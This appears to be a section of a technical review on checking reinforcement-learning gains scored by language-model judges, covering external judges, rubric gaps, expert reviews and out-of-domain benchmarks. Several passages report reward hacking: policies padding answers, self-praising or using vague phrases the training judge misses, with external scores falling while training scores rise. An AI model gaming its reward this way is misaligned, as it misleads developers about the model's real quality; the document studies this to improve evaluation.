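Chang and colleagues separately checked the closed models for favouritism. They had How2Judge, GPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus score procedures written by GPT, Gemini and Claude models. The scores varied, but all four judges ranked the models in the same order, so no judge favoured its own family enough to move it to the top. Smaller biases could remain, because the models' scores are far apart. How2Judge scored GPT 5 at 68.0, Claude 4.5 Opus at 64.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 56.1, so a judge could add several points to the Gemini model's score without changing its rank.

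The check also doesn't cover the trained models. None of the closed models had been trained against How2Judge, so their procedures couldn't contain faults that training had selected because How2Judge misses them. The check included no Qwen models either, although How2Judge is one.

Judges can rank models almost identically and still disagree about the size of a gain. How2Judge and GPT 5 rank the six entries, three models before and after training, in the same order, and Gemini swaps only two, which it scored 0.2 points apart. But Qwen3-4B's gain is almost a third smaller when GPT 5 scores it than when How2Judge does.

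Rankings are more useful for choosing between training methods. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) re-scored its trained policies with GPT-4.1 in place of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its method still came first on all four benchmarks. The method is therefore less likely to have won because of a bias specific to one judge, but the two judges could share an error that favours it.

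Absolute scores vary so much between judges that a trained model's score means little unless the same judge has also scored the starting model. This becomes a problem when companies withdraw old models. *QUBRIC* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 as its external judge, but that model was retired before the last experiments, so the researchers switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and re-scored every model in each new comparison, including the starting one. Repeating the check with newer judges should be affordable. Re-scoring all three of Chang and colleagues' models, before and after training, takes 42,000 verdicts, which would cost about 90 dollars at GPT 5's price.

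### Following two scores through training

Comparing only a model's first and last versions can miss a decline during training. For example, the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge scored higher on HealthBench at the end of training than at the start, but its score had peaked at step 200 and then fallen. Chang and colleagues re-scored only the starting models and the models at step 1,000, so their external scores may also have peaked earlier.

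Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, instead scored their policies with two judges every 20 steps. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, as the external judge. Both judges applied the same rubrics to answers on benchmarks not used in training, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The paper is mainly about a method for reducing reward hacking, but it also includes runs without that method.

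In the 8-billion-parameter model's medical run, both scores rose at first. The external score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. The external score also fell after its peak in the other runs:

| Model size | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
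|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

The size of the gap at any one checkpoint isn't evidence of reward hacking, since one judge may simply be more lenient. The change in the gap is more informative. Suppose q(t) is the true quality at step t and each judge has a fixed bias:

training judge's score = q(t) + b₁

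external judge's score = q(t) + b₂

The two scores differ by b₁ − b₂ at every step, so their curves must rise and fall together. They still move in the same direction if a judge compresses the scale, as long as it always gives better answers higher scores. One score can keep rising while the other falls only if at least one judge's errors change as the policy changes.

This argument doesn't show which judge has changed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the external judge could have become less accurate as the answers changed, for example by marking down a new style too harshly, so they examined the answers. Late in the science run, every answer reached the length limit, and the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. The training judge's errors were also almost all in the policy's favour. It rejected at most 3.1% of the criteria that the external judge accepted,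 but in the later part of most runs, the external judge rejected about 40% or more of the criteria that the training judge accepted. Both findings suggest that the training judge was the one that had changed.

Scores that rise together are weaker evidence than scores that diverge, because both can rise while quality falls if the two judges overlook the same new fault. The method is more useful in long runs. At GPT 5's price, scoring all 7,000 How2Bench items every 20 steps of a 1,000-step run would cost about $750, and scoring a sample of 1,000 items would cost just over $100.

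### Judges without the rubric

In the checks described so far, the external judges mostly applied the same criteria as the training judge. Bansal and colleagues removed the criteria in their work on rewriting search questions. For each question, the trained model wrote a search query, a search system fetched documents, and a second model used them to write an answer. An OpenCompass judge and Mistral 7B then scored the answer from 1 to 10 for overall quality. Both judges received the question and a correct answer, but not the four criteria used in training.

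The researchers compared models trained with and without the experts' criteria in the reward; both kinds of training also rewarded good search results. When the system fetched three documents, adding the criteria raised the judges' average score from 0.743 to about 0.755 or 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten documents, it rose from 0.753 to between 0.759 and 0.762. These gains are small, but both judges' scores rose with every weighting of the criteria. The share of questions with the answer in the first three documents, which is measured without a judge, also rose from 71.9% to about 74%. This improvement would not be expected if the model had only learned to raise the training judge's score.

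However, this comparison doesn't show how much the policy improved over its untrained version. The evidence that the two judges were independent is also weaker than the paper suggests. Bansal and colleagues cite an average disagreement of 12%, measured as the spread between the two scores. But Mistral 7B's scores were about 0.21 higher on average, and that difference alone would produce a spread of about 11%.

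In an equivalent test for procedures, a judge would assess whether the steps would achieve the goal without seeing the reference or the definition of a critical failure. Chang and colleagues don't report such a test. The judge would have to rely on its own knowledge, which might not include the 30-day wait in the flat sale, but it could detect a problem that the reference also has.

Judges can also compare answers from before and after training side by side. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) did this with four language models and a small group of non-experts. A majority of the models preferred the trained policy's answer in 63.3% of comparisons and the original's in 13.3%. People also favored the trained policy's answers, by 50.7% to 8.7%, but judged many more comparisons to be ties.

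### Choosing a checkpoint

If an external judge's score peaks partway through training and developers keep the highest-scoring checkpoint, that score is no longer a fully external check on the model, because they used it to choose the model.

Part of the problem is luck, because each peak in Yang and colleagues' results is the highest of about 30 external scores. If 30 checkpoints were equally good and each score had an independent random error of about 1 point, the highest score would overstate quality by about 2 points on average. Real checkpoints are tested on the same questions, so their errors are more alike and the overstatement is smaller. Luck of this size couldn't explain the falls of 16 to 22 points in science, but it could account for part of the 3-point fall in the larger model's medical run.

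The judge's systematic errors can also affect which checkpoint is chosen. Suppose two checkpoints write equally sound procedures, but the later one more often uses phrases like "appropriate cycling conditions", which GPT 5 doesn't penalise. GPT 5's score would favour the later checkpoint and overstate its quality. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new questions removes the effect of luck in the selection but not this bias, so a different judge has to provide the final score. Still, selecting one checkpoint from 30 leaves far less room for exploiting a judge's errors than training on thousands of its rewards does.

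Chang and colleagues report results at step 1,000 for all three models and don't describe using GPT 5 or Gemini to choose a checkpoint. Their external scores shouldn't have this problem, though stopping at a fixed step may miss a better model.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to choose a stopping point without any judge. It uses the probabilities that the policy assigns to its own answers:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions.
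2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers when it can see the rubric.
3. Calculate the same average when it can't see the rubric.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

The difference is usually negative, because the answers are more likely when the rubric is visible. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it. In all four of their runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the external panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at the last checkpoint or the one before. With the weak judge, both the measure and the panel's score peaked partway through training.

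Developers could use this measure to choose a checkpoint and keep the external judges for the final evaluation. But a margin of 100 steps is wide in a run of a few hundred, and the measure depends on the policy's own understanding of the rubric. It can show when the policy has stopped learning to meet the written criteria, but not whether meeting them makes the answers better.

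## Errors that judges share because they apply the same criteria

GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rescored the trained models' procedures with the same instructions and reference procedures that How2Judge had used. Even if all three judges applied them perfectly, they would all miss any fault that the instructions and references don't cover. One way to see this is to split an answer's quality into two parts:

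quality = C + U

A procedure's quality is C + U, where C is the part that the criteria cover and U is everything else that matters to the user. A judge that follows the criteria gives a score of C plus some error of its own. With more judges, the individual errors tend to cancel, so the average score gets closer to C but not to C + U. In Kohli's formula for the number of independent judges, φ is 1 for a fault that none of the judges looks for, so a panel of any size counts as one judge.

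Training can widen the gap. The policy earns its reward from C, and U can fall without costing it anything.

### The same three judges with and without a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model they had trained with the strong judge, which had rarely given credit wrongly. They compared its answers to 500 questions with those of the untrained model. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged each pair of answers with the question's rubric and again without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

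On 432 of the questions, a majority of the judges picked a winner both times:

| | Untrained model wins without the rubric | Trained model wins without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model wins with the rubric | 51 | 8 |
| Trained model wins with the rubric | 304 | 69 |

Which model won with the rubric barely predicted which model won without it. Without the rubric, the untrained model won on 82% of the questions where the trained model had won with the rubric, and on 86% of those where the trained model had lost with it.

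The judges without the rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Even without the rubric, the judges had some criteria. Their instructions listed the first five qualities in the table, told them to count false claims, and said that an answer listing many items but getting several wrong should score below a shorter, accurate one. The experiment therefore compared two sets of criteria, and the second penalised long answers with errors, which the trained model tended to write. All three judges gave the trained model lower overall scores without the rubric. This doesn't settle which answers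 would be better for a patient, but it shows that the choice of criteria can reverse the result while the judges stay the same, and that agreement between models from different companies doesn't protect against this.

A stronger training judge reduced the problem but did not remove it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

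The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench, where doctors wrote the rubrics. The two ways of judging gave the same winner on 58.5% of questions. The overall score without a rubric fell only slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41, while the model's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31. A model can therefore improve a lot on an outside benchmark with expert-written criteria and still score slightly lower with judges who don't use those criteria.

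### Rubrics that mostly reward adding things

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the rubrics. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what each one asks the judge to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The table shows some of the types, with the percentage of criteria the model met before and after training:

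| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Contains no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids some other unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer could mislead someone. Under such a rubric, a policy can raise its score by adding facts, disclaimers and headings, and it loses little if some of the additions are wrong. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training.

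Longer answers also contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through training and found that answers meeting more of the criteria for including things tended to make more claims (correlation 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The correlation with the share of claims that were false was about zero. So the policy may have made more errors mainly because it made more claims, rather than because each claim was more likely to be false.

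They stress that this evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. A direct test would be to retrain the policy with different rubric weights or more criteria for errors, which they leave to future work. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding faults, so the smaller disagreement there fits their explanation. But the policy's answers also lengthened much less on HealthBench questions, which alone could account for the difference.

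In *How2Everything*, excessive length is a smaller risk than the judges' shared dependence on the reference, because the length reward kept procedures close to the reference's length and How2Judge can fail a procedure for a harmful extra step.

### When the reference procedure is wrong

Chang and colleagues tell the judge to trust the reference over outside knowledge, so it doesn't check whether the reference is correct. One worked example in the judge's prompt is a treatment for head lice made of tea tree oil and apple cider vinegar. The judge has to check whether a model's version of the treatment leaves out or repeats a step, but not whether the mixture gets rid of lice.

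These instructions are reasonable because an 8-billion-parameter judge gets many facts wrong on its own, and a fixed reference makes its verdicts more consistent. But the judge then repeats the reference's mistakes. GPT-4.1 rejected about 240 of the 7,000 How2Bench references, which it had extracted and rewritten itself, and the true number of faulty ones is probably higher.

One of the example references that Chang and colleagues publish looks faulty. The goal is to install a waterproofing system in an underground space. The five steps are to specify a suitable product, ensure that the membrane bonds to the structure, specify a system for both floors and walls, confirm that the installers have training, and have the manufacturer check that the membrane suits the site. No step covers installing the membrane, and the check on whether it suits the site comes last. An answer that explained how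 to clean the wall, apply the membrane and seal the joints would be closer to the goal, but it might fail for leaving out the manufacturer's check.

A reference with a missing step can also lead the judge to accept bad procedures. Suppose the web page about selling a share of a flat had omitted the waiting period. The reference would then have four steps, and a procedure that skipped the wait would pass How2Judge, GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would probably pass the human annotators too, because they compared procedures with the same kind of reference. To include the wait, a policy would have to fit it into one of the four steps, and it would get no extra reward for doing so.

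How-to pages probably tend to leave out the same kinds of things, such as legal deadlines or safety checks that the writer takes for granted. The pipeline also deletes warnings or turns them into positive actions. Random gaps would mostly slow learning down, but systematic ones could teach a model to omit what web pages usually omit, and its score would rise under every judge that uses references made from those pages.

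The request also depends on the reference, because GPT-4.1 fitted the goal and the list of resources to the reference steps. A list that includes "notary" and "letter with a list of contents" reveals part of the answer. In the regression on seven models' procedures, each additional resource was associated with about 3% higher odds of passing, controlling for topic, length and number of steps. The list can also repeat the reference's omissions. If a reference for replacing a socket never mentions a voltage tester, the list won't include one, and the prompt asks the model to reach the goal with the listed resources. Chang and colleagues describe the list and the fixed number of steps as experimental controls that don't represent normal use.

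### Refusals scored as failures

GPT 5 declined to give instructions for copying a plasmid, and How2Judge counted the refusal as a critical failure. This is reasonable in an evaluation, since a refusal doesn't help the user reach the goal, but using the same score as a reward would discourage a policy from refusing.

The format and length rewards can make this pressure stronger. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a request. Three are sound procedures with a total reward of 3, four are faulty procedures with a total of 2, and one is a single sentence declining to help. The refusal fails the judge and the format check and, at a fifth of the reference length, gets a length reward of only 0.02. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

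| Answer | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sound procedure | 3 | +0.95 |
| Faulty procedure | 2 | −0.14 |
| Short refusal | 0.02 | −2.29 |

Training would discourage the refusal about 16 times as strongly as a faulty procedure. GPT 5's actual refusal had four numbered sentences, matching the number of steps in the reference, so it would have passed the format check and been penalized less.

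The effect depends on how often the policy refuses before training. Chang and colleagues saw only occasional refusals, mostly from frontier models, so the three open models they trained may have rarely refused to begin with. However, they don't report refusal rates before and after training, and none of their 12 other benchmarks is designed to measure refusals of dangerous requests.

The researchers acknowledge that how-to instructions on subjects such as health, law and chemicals can be sensitive, and that training models to produce unsafe instructions could enable harm. Before releasing the data, they planned to remove personal information and procedures involving regulated or high-risk activities, and to document the intended uses and known limitations. Removing dangerous requests addresses the problem directly, because the policy then loses reward for refusing only when it should have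 helped. But borderline requests will remain after any filtering, and a model that learns to always answer can also end up answering the kinds of requests that the filter removed.

### Experts who read the plans

Human experts can notice faults that a rubric's author didn't think of. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used experts to check a model trained to write research plans. A research plan is much like a procedure in that it sets out how to reach a goal, many different plans can work, and carrying one out is slow and expensive.

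Their policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a copy of the same model graded its plans:

1. Llama 4 Maverick read a published paper and wrote a research goal, a reference solution and a list of criteria for a good plan. Claude 4 Sonnet then selected the best goal from each paper and ten criteria to go with it.
2. The policy saw only the goal and wrote eight plans of up to 750 words.
3. A frozen copy of the untrained policy graded each plan with the criteria and the reference solution in front of it. It first listed the plan's weaknesses. Then, for each criterion, it named any of seven general guidelines that the relevant part of the plan broke, such as being specific or being efficient in cost and effort.
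4. A criterion counted as met only if the grader named no violation. The reward was the share of criteria met, with a penalty of 1 for a plan that was too long or wrongly formatted.

A grader that is no more capable than the policy can still give a useful signal this way, because checking a plan against a list is easier than guessing what is on the list.

During training, Goel and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger grader, score the plans using the same criteria and guidelines as a copy of the policy. Both graders' scores rose until about step 120. After that, the copy's scores kept rising while Claude's began to diverge, and the plans started to include unnecessary detail. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100. On cost and effort, the copy's scores improved while Claude's declined.

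They then recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from before and after training for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each goal and had 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in all. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its average score was 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model. On individual qualities, they preferred the trained model's plan this often:

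| Quality | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sound and thorough | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless steps | 36.4% |

This is better evidence of improvement than another judge's score, but it also shows that the trained plans were harder to carry out as well as more thorough. A similar trade could easily make household procedures worse overall, since the person following them may not have the expertise to cut unnecessary steps. The problem was already visible in Claude's falling marks for cost and effort. A judge with the same criteria could detect it because one of the guidelines mentioned efficiency, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics gave little weight to what went wrong in their runs.

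The experts often disagreed about individual plans. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the untrained model's for 2. If each expert had independently had a 70% chance of picking the trained model's plan for every goal, the expected numbers would be about 34 and 3. The study is therefore much better evidence that plans improved on average than of which plans improved. A later abstract of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that the experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

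For medicine and other sciences, Goel and colleagues relied on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet to grade plans against the extracted criteria. They report relative improvements of 12 to 22%, but any gaps in the criteria would affect all three models' scores.

### Criteria that repeat the question

Drawing the request and the criteria from the same text creates another problem that every judge will share. *PaperGym* (2026), another project on training models to write research plans, points out that a policy can then earn its reward by paraphrasing the question. In an example that Goel and colleagues publish, the research goal asks for a framework that is "fully automated" and scalable to many tools, and the rubric has a criterion for each of these requirements. A plan that repeats these phrases has a good chance of satisfying a lenient grader. About half the criteria check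 requirements stated in the goal, and the rest check features that the goal doesn't mention.

*PaperGym* instead writes the question from a paper's aims and background, and the criteria from its methods and experiments. This cut leakage of criteria into the question to 3.7%, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in existing datasets. In three-way comparisons, models trained on its data won 58.1% of the time, against 28.2% for models trained on the science part of RubricHub, the collection from which Mahmoud and colleagues took their rubrics. The datasets probably differ in other ways too, so the lower leakage may not explain the whole advantage.

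*How2Everything* leaks some of the reference by design, since the resource list is drawn from it. In the flat sale example, a model could write most of the step about posting the letter by rewording the request. It couldn't find the 30-day wait that way, so the request still tests the most important part. A procedure would be a much weaker test if its resource list made all the critical steps obvious.

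### How well models choose between proposals

Removing the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, only helps if judges can recognise quality without it. Their ability to do this for research seems limited. When the panel of models graded plans by the same guidelines as Goel and colleagues' experts, its agreement with them was 0.297 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If both verdicts were equally common, the panel and the experts would agree on about 65% of plans.

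*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark includes only labels they felt strongly confident about. The paper estimates that human researchers agree 77% of the time on the resulting 92 pairs. The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60%. With so few pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

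Everyday procedures are easier to judge than research proposals, and How2Judge's agreement with human annotators was much higher, at 80.5%. But the annotators labelled only procedures that lay people can assess, and both they and the judge had a reference. For specialist procedures without a reference, models' agreement with humans could be closer to the level found for research proposals.

### Carrying out the steps

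Judges and experts who read a plan both have to predict whether it would work. Carrying out the plan shows whether it does. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) came close to this for computer experiments. The model had 60 minutes to reproduce a figure from a published paper without seeing the original, so it had to run an experiment instead of describing one. The judge, a coding agent based on GPT-5.5, then had ten minutes to inspect the work and could rerun the code.

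By that judge's scores, the trained 27-billion-parameter model beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine-learning tasks and 60% of tasks from other sciences. The judge still used a rubric, which could have gaps, but it had much better evidence than a judge of written plans. If a plan leaves out an essential step, the code may crash or produce the wrong figure, whether or not the rubric mentions that step. Falck and colleagues also collected 117 rankings from 20 researchers who, like the judge, could examine the code and results.

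Many household procedures would be easy to test. Chang and colleagues' list of failures includes a slow-cooker recipe for spiced nuts that gives no times or lid settings, only the instruction to cook until the glaze thickens. Someone with a slow cooker could find out in an afternoon whether the nuts come out crisp. If they did, the judge was too strict. A trial could also show that the judge was too lenient, which can happen when the reference and the model's procedure both leave out something essential.

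A useful trial could be fairly small. If volunteers followed 200 procedures written before training and 200 written after it, the difference in success rates would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a gain of 13 points. At an hour per procedure and the 28 dollars an hour that Chang and colleagues paid their annotators, the trial would cost about 11,200 dollars plus materials. The volunteers shouldn't know which model wrote the steps. They would also have to follow the steps literally, because skilled people can fix mistakes without noticing, as a good cook does with a bad recipe.

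Such a trial would cover only procedures that are quick and safe to attempt. One of the health references describes a daily routine for preventing leg ulcers, and it could take years to learn whether it worked. A mistake in the flat sale might go unnoticed until a co-owner went to court. For these procedures, it is more practical to have a doctor or a notary read the steps without the reference. Chang and colleagues warn that their score can't replace expert review or real execution where safety is critical.

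## What out-of-domain benchmarks and control experiments add

External judges and human readers can test whether a model's procedures have improved, but not what else training has changed. A model that writes better instructions for selling a flat may have become worse at programming, or better at reasoning in general. Chang and colleagues therefore tested their three models on 12 *out-of-domain benchmarks*, which measure abilities that the training didn't target. They also ran control experiments to check whether the gains on How2Bench came from something other than better procedures, such as learning the answer format or recalling web pages.

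### Twelve benchmarks before and after training

The table shows how many points each score changed. The last column gives the typical standard deviation when the same model repeats a test, which Ai2 measured for *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a family of open models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo 3 7B Think | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Professional knowledge | +1.54 | +0.95 | +5.07 | – |
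| GPQA | Graduate-level science | −0.23 | −0.23 | +0.89 | 1.48 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | −1.20 | +0.50 | −2.30 | 0.56 |
| AlpacaEval | General requests | +2.95 | +0.32 | +1.44 | 1.24 |
| HumanEval+ | Coding | +3.48 | −1.71 | −1.04 | 0.46 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding | −0.22 | −0.21 | −2.45 | 0.29 |
| MBPP+ | Coding | −0.48 | +0.66 | −0.52 | 0.27 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −0.31 | −0.38 | +0.38 | – |
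| Minerva | Harder mathematics | +0.07 | +0.72 | +0.18 | 0.25 |
| Omega | Unfamiliar mathematics | −2.80 | 0.00 | +2.40 | 0.56 |
| AIME24 | Competition mathematics | 0.00 | −2.09 | +3.13 | 0.54 |
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | +3.44 | +2.19 | +5.42 | – |
| **Mean change** | | **+0.52** | **+0.06** | **+1.05** | |

Of the 36 scores, 19 rose, 15 fell and 2 stayed the same. Chang and colleagues conclude that training caused no systematic decline, and the averages support this. If the gains of 10 to 13 points on How2Bench had come with a broad loss of ability, it should have shown up in these scores.

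The average may still hide a loss in one area, most likely coding. Seven of the nine coding scores fell, including all three models' scores on LiveCodeBench. If rises and falls were equally likely, seven or more of the nine would fall about 9% of the time, so this could be chance. The nine scores fell by only 0.28 points on average, and the only clear loss was Olmo's 2.45-point drop on LiveCodeBench.

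### Which changes are larger than the noise

Models that reason before answering choose their words partly at random, so their scores vary from run to run. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that settings such as the batch size can also shift scores. The standard deviation of the difference between two scores is √2 times that of a single score. On GPQA it is 1.48 × √2, or 2.1 points, so none of the three changes there is clearly more than noise. On LiveCodeBench it is 0.4 points, and Olmo's drop is about six times that.

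Ai2 measured this variation for nine of the 12 benchmarks, which cover 27 of the changes in the table. Nine of those 27 changes, four rises and five falls, are larger than two standard deviations, whereas noise alone would produce one or two. Training therefore probably changed the models' other abilities, but in no consistent direction. The calculation is approximate because Ai2 averaged the variation over 14 models, and Chang and colleagues may have used slightly different settings.

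The benchmarks also can't show that learning to write procedures caused these changes, because any 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning might move the scores this much. A useful comparison would be a model trained on the same requests with only the format and length rewards, but Chang and colleagues don't report one.

Olmo has the largest average gain, but most of it comes from two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and AIME25 account for 10.5 of the 12.6 points it gained in total, and its scores on the other ten rose by 0.2 points on average.

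AIME25 is a competition exam with 30 problems. The published scores are all whole multiples of 1/960, which is consistent with 32 attempts at each problem. *Ambient LLMs* (2026), which used Ai2's version of the test, found that 32 attempts keep the sampling error to about one point. But repeating the same problems doesn't make them more representative of mathematics in general. Olmo's gain of 5.42 points is 52 more correct attempts out of 960, which a model could achieve by learning to solve two more problems reliably. The Qwen models' results were different on AIME24, the previous year's exam. Averaged over both exams, Qwen3-4B gained 1.7 points, Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing and Olmo gained 4.3.

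The starting scores on these two exams are also suspiciously low. On AIME25, Olmo started at 38.5 and Qwen3-8B at 47.3, but *Olmo 3* reports 64.6 and 67.8 for the same models. Both models' starting scores on ZebraLogic and LiveCodeBench, however, were within a point of those in *Olmo 3*.

A limit on answer length could explain the gap. Ai2's settings for the two papers, as described in *Ambient LLMs*, cut answers off at 16,384 tokens, while the evaluations in *Olmo 3* allowed 32,768. If Chang and colleagues used the shorter limit, many attempts may have ended before the model reached an answer. Training that made a model reason more briefly would then raise its score even if it got no better at mathematics. Comparing reasoning length before and after training would test this.

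The rise on MMLU-Pro is harder to dismiss, because the test has thousands of questions and all three models improved. This may mean that practice with procedures helps with other questions. But Olmo started at only 44.5, well below the smaller Qwen3-4B at 60.2, so some of its 5-point rise could come from finishing more answers or stating them in a form the marking program recognises. Chang and colleagues don't break down the scores in a way that would separate these explanations.

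AlpacaEval is the only one of the 12 benchmarks scored by a language model, which compares the tested model's answers with another model's. All three models improved on it, but by less than two standard deviations of the noise. Even a larger rise would be ambiguous, because a policy trained on one judge's scores may have picked up habits that other judges also score highly.

Ai2's test suite for the Olmo models includes safety tests and two tests of precise instruction following, IFEval and IFBench. Chang and colleagues used none of these, so their results can't show whether the models became worse at following detailed instructions or more willing to answer dangerous requests.

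### A general test can miss reward hacking

Wang and colleagues tested what benchmarks show when a policy is known to have exploited its judge. In their experiments with planted biases, they also trained a version of Qwen3-4B on each set of tasks without any bias in the reward. They then tested all the models on three benchmarks. One matched the training task (IFBench for the instruction-following requests in VerInstruct, HealthBench for the medical conversations). The other two were general benchmarks, Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares answers to difficult chatbot requests, and WritingBench, which measures writing.

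| Training data | Model | Matching test | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Untrained | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| | No planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| | Wording | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| | Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| | Format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench | Untrained | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| | No planted bias | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| | Wording | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
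| | Self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| | Tone | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |

In the VerInstruct setting, the model that learned to praise its own answers scored 23.7 on IFBench, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without a planted bias. On Arena-Hard, it scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5, so a developer who used Arena-Hard to choose between them would pick the model that had exploited its judge. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language model that scores Arena-Hard happens to give the exploitative style higher scores. They ran each setting once, so the 2-point difference may be partly luck, but Arena-Hard clearly failed to reveal a large loss on the task itself.

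A before-and-after comparison like Chang and colleagues' would show no harm from training the self-praising model, which scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model. The model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5, so the same comparison would suggest that its training had done damage.

The matching test can also be misleading if the only comparison is with the untrained model. The medical model that learned to add warm closing remarks scored 43.2 on HealthBench, slightly above its starting score of 42.8. The unbiased run scored 47.4, so the model missed most of the available improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy, trained with a weak judge, also finished above its starting score on HealthBench after losing part of its gain. Real projects have no unbiased judge with which to train a comparison model, so they can't measure this kind of loss directly.

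General tests sometimes reveal reward hacking. Self-praise on the medical task lowered all three scores, and every VerInstruct run with a planted bias scored well below the unbiased run on WritingBench. Whether a test reveals reward hacking seems to depend on whether the learned habit affects what the test measures.

Most of Chang and colleagues' 12 benchmarks measure mathematics, coding, logic or factual knowledge, with answers that a program can check. A model that had learned to write "appropriate cycling conditions" in place of temperatures and times would score no lower on them. Stable scores are good evidence against broad damage to those abilities, but they are little help in judging whether the extra procedures that How2Judge passes are sound.

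### Learning the format

A model might score higher on How2Bench after training just because it has learned to write numbered lists with the right number of steps. To test this, Chang and colleagues varied how much the model knew before it learned the task. They took copies of Olmo 3 7B saved at several points in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Each copy then got the same supervised fine-tuning on procedures, followed by the same reinforcement learning with How2Judge.

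The reasoning was that even a partly trained model can learn to write a numbered list, so if the gains came from the format, copies saved early and late in pretraining should gain about the same amount. Supervised fine-tuning fit that pattern, adding between 3.4 and 5.4 points to each copy. But reinforcement learning added 3.56 points to the copy saved a tenth of the way through pretraining and 20.33 points to the fully pretrained one.

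The number of formatting errors gives more direct evidence. Before the further training, the fully pretrained copy wrote the wrong number of steps for 3.4% of How2Bench requests and repeated a step word for word in 1.5%. Even if fixing all of these errors turned each failure into a pass, the score would rise by less than 5 points. That is under a quarter of what reinforcement learning added, and the supervised stage had probably fixed many of the errors already. The models in the main experiment had even less to gain from such fixes, because instruction-trained models rarely get the number of steps wrong.

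In larger models, too, scores can rise substantially without any improvement in format. An early version of Olmo 3 32B wrote the wrong number of steps for 1.2% of requests and scored 17.1. The finished instruction-trained version, Olmo 3.1, did so for 1.7% of requests but scored 42.5.

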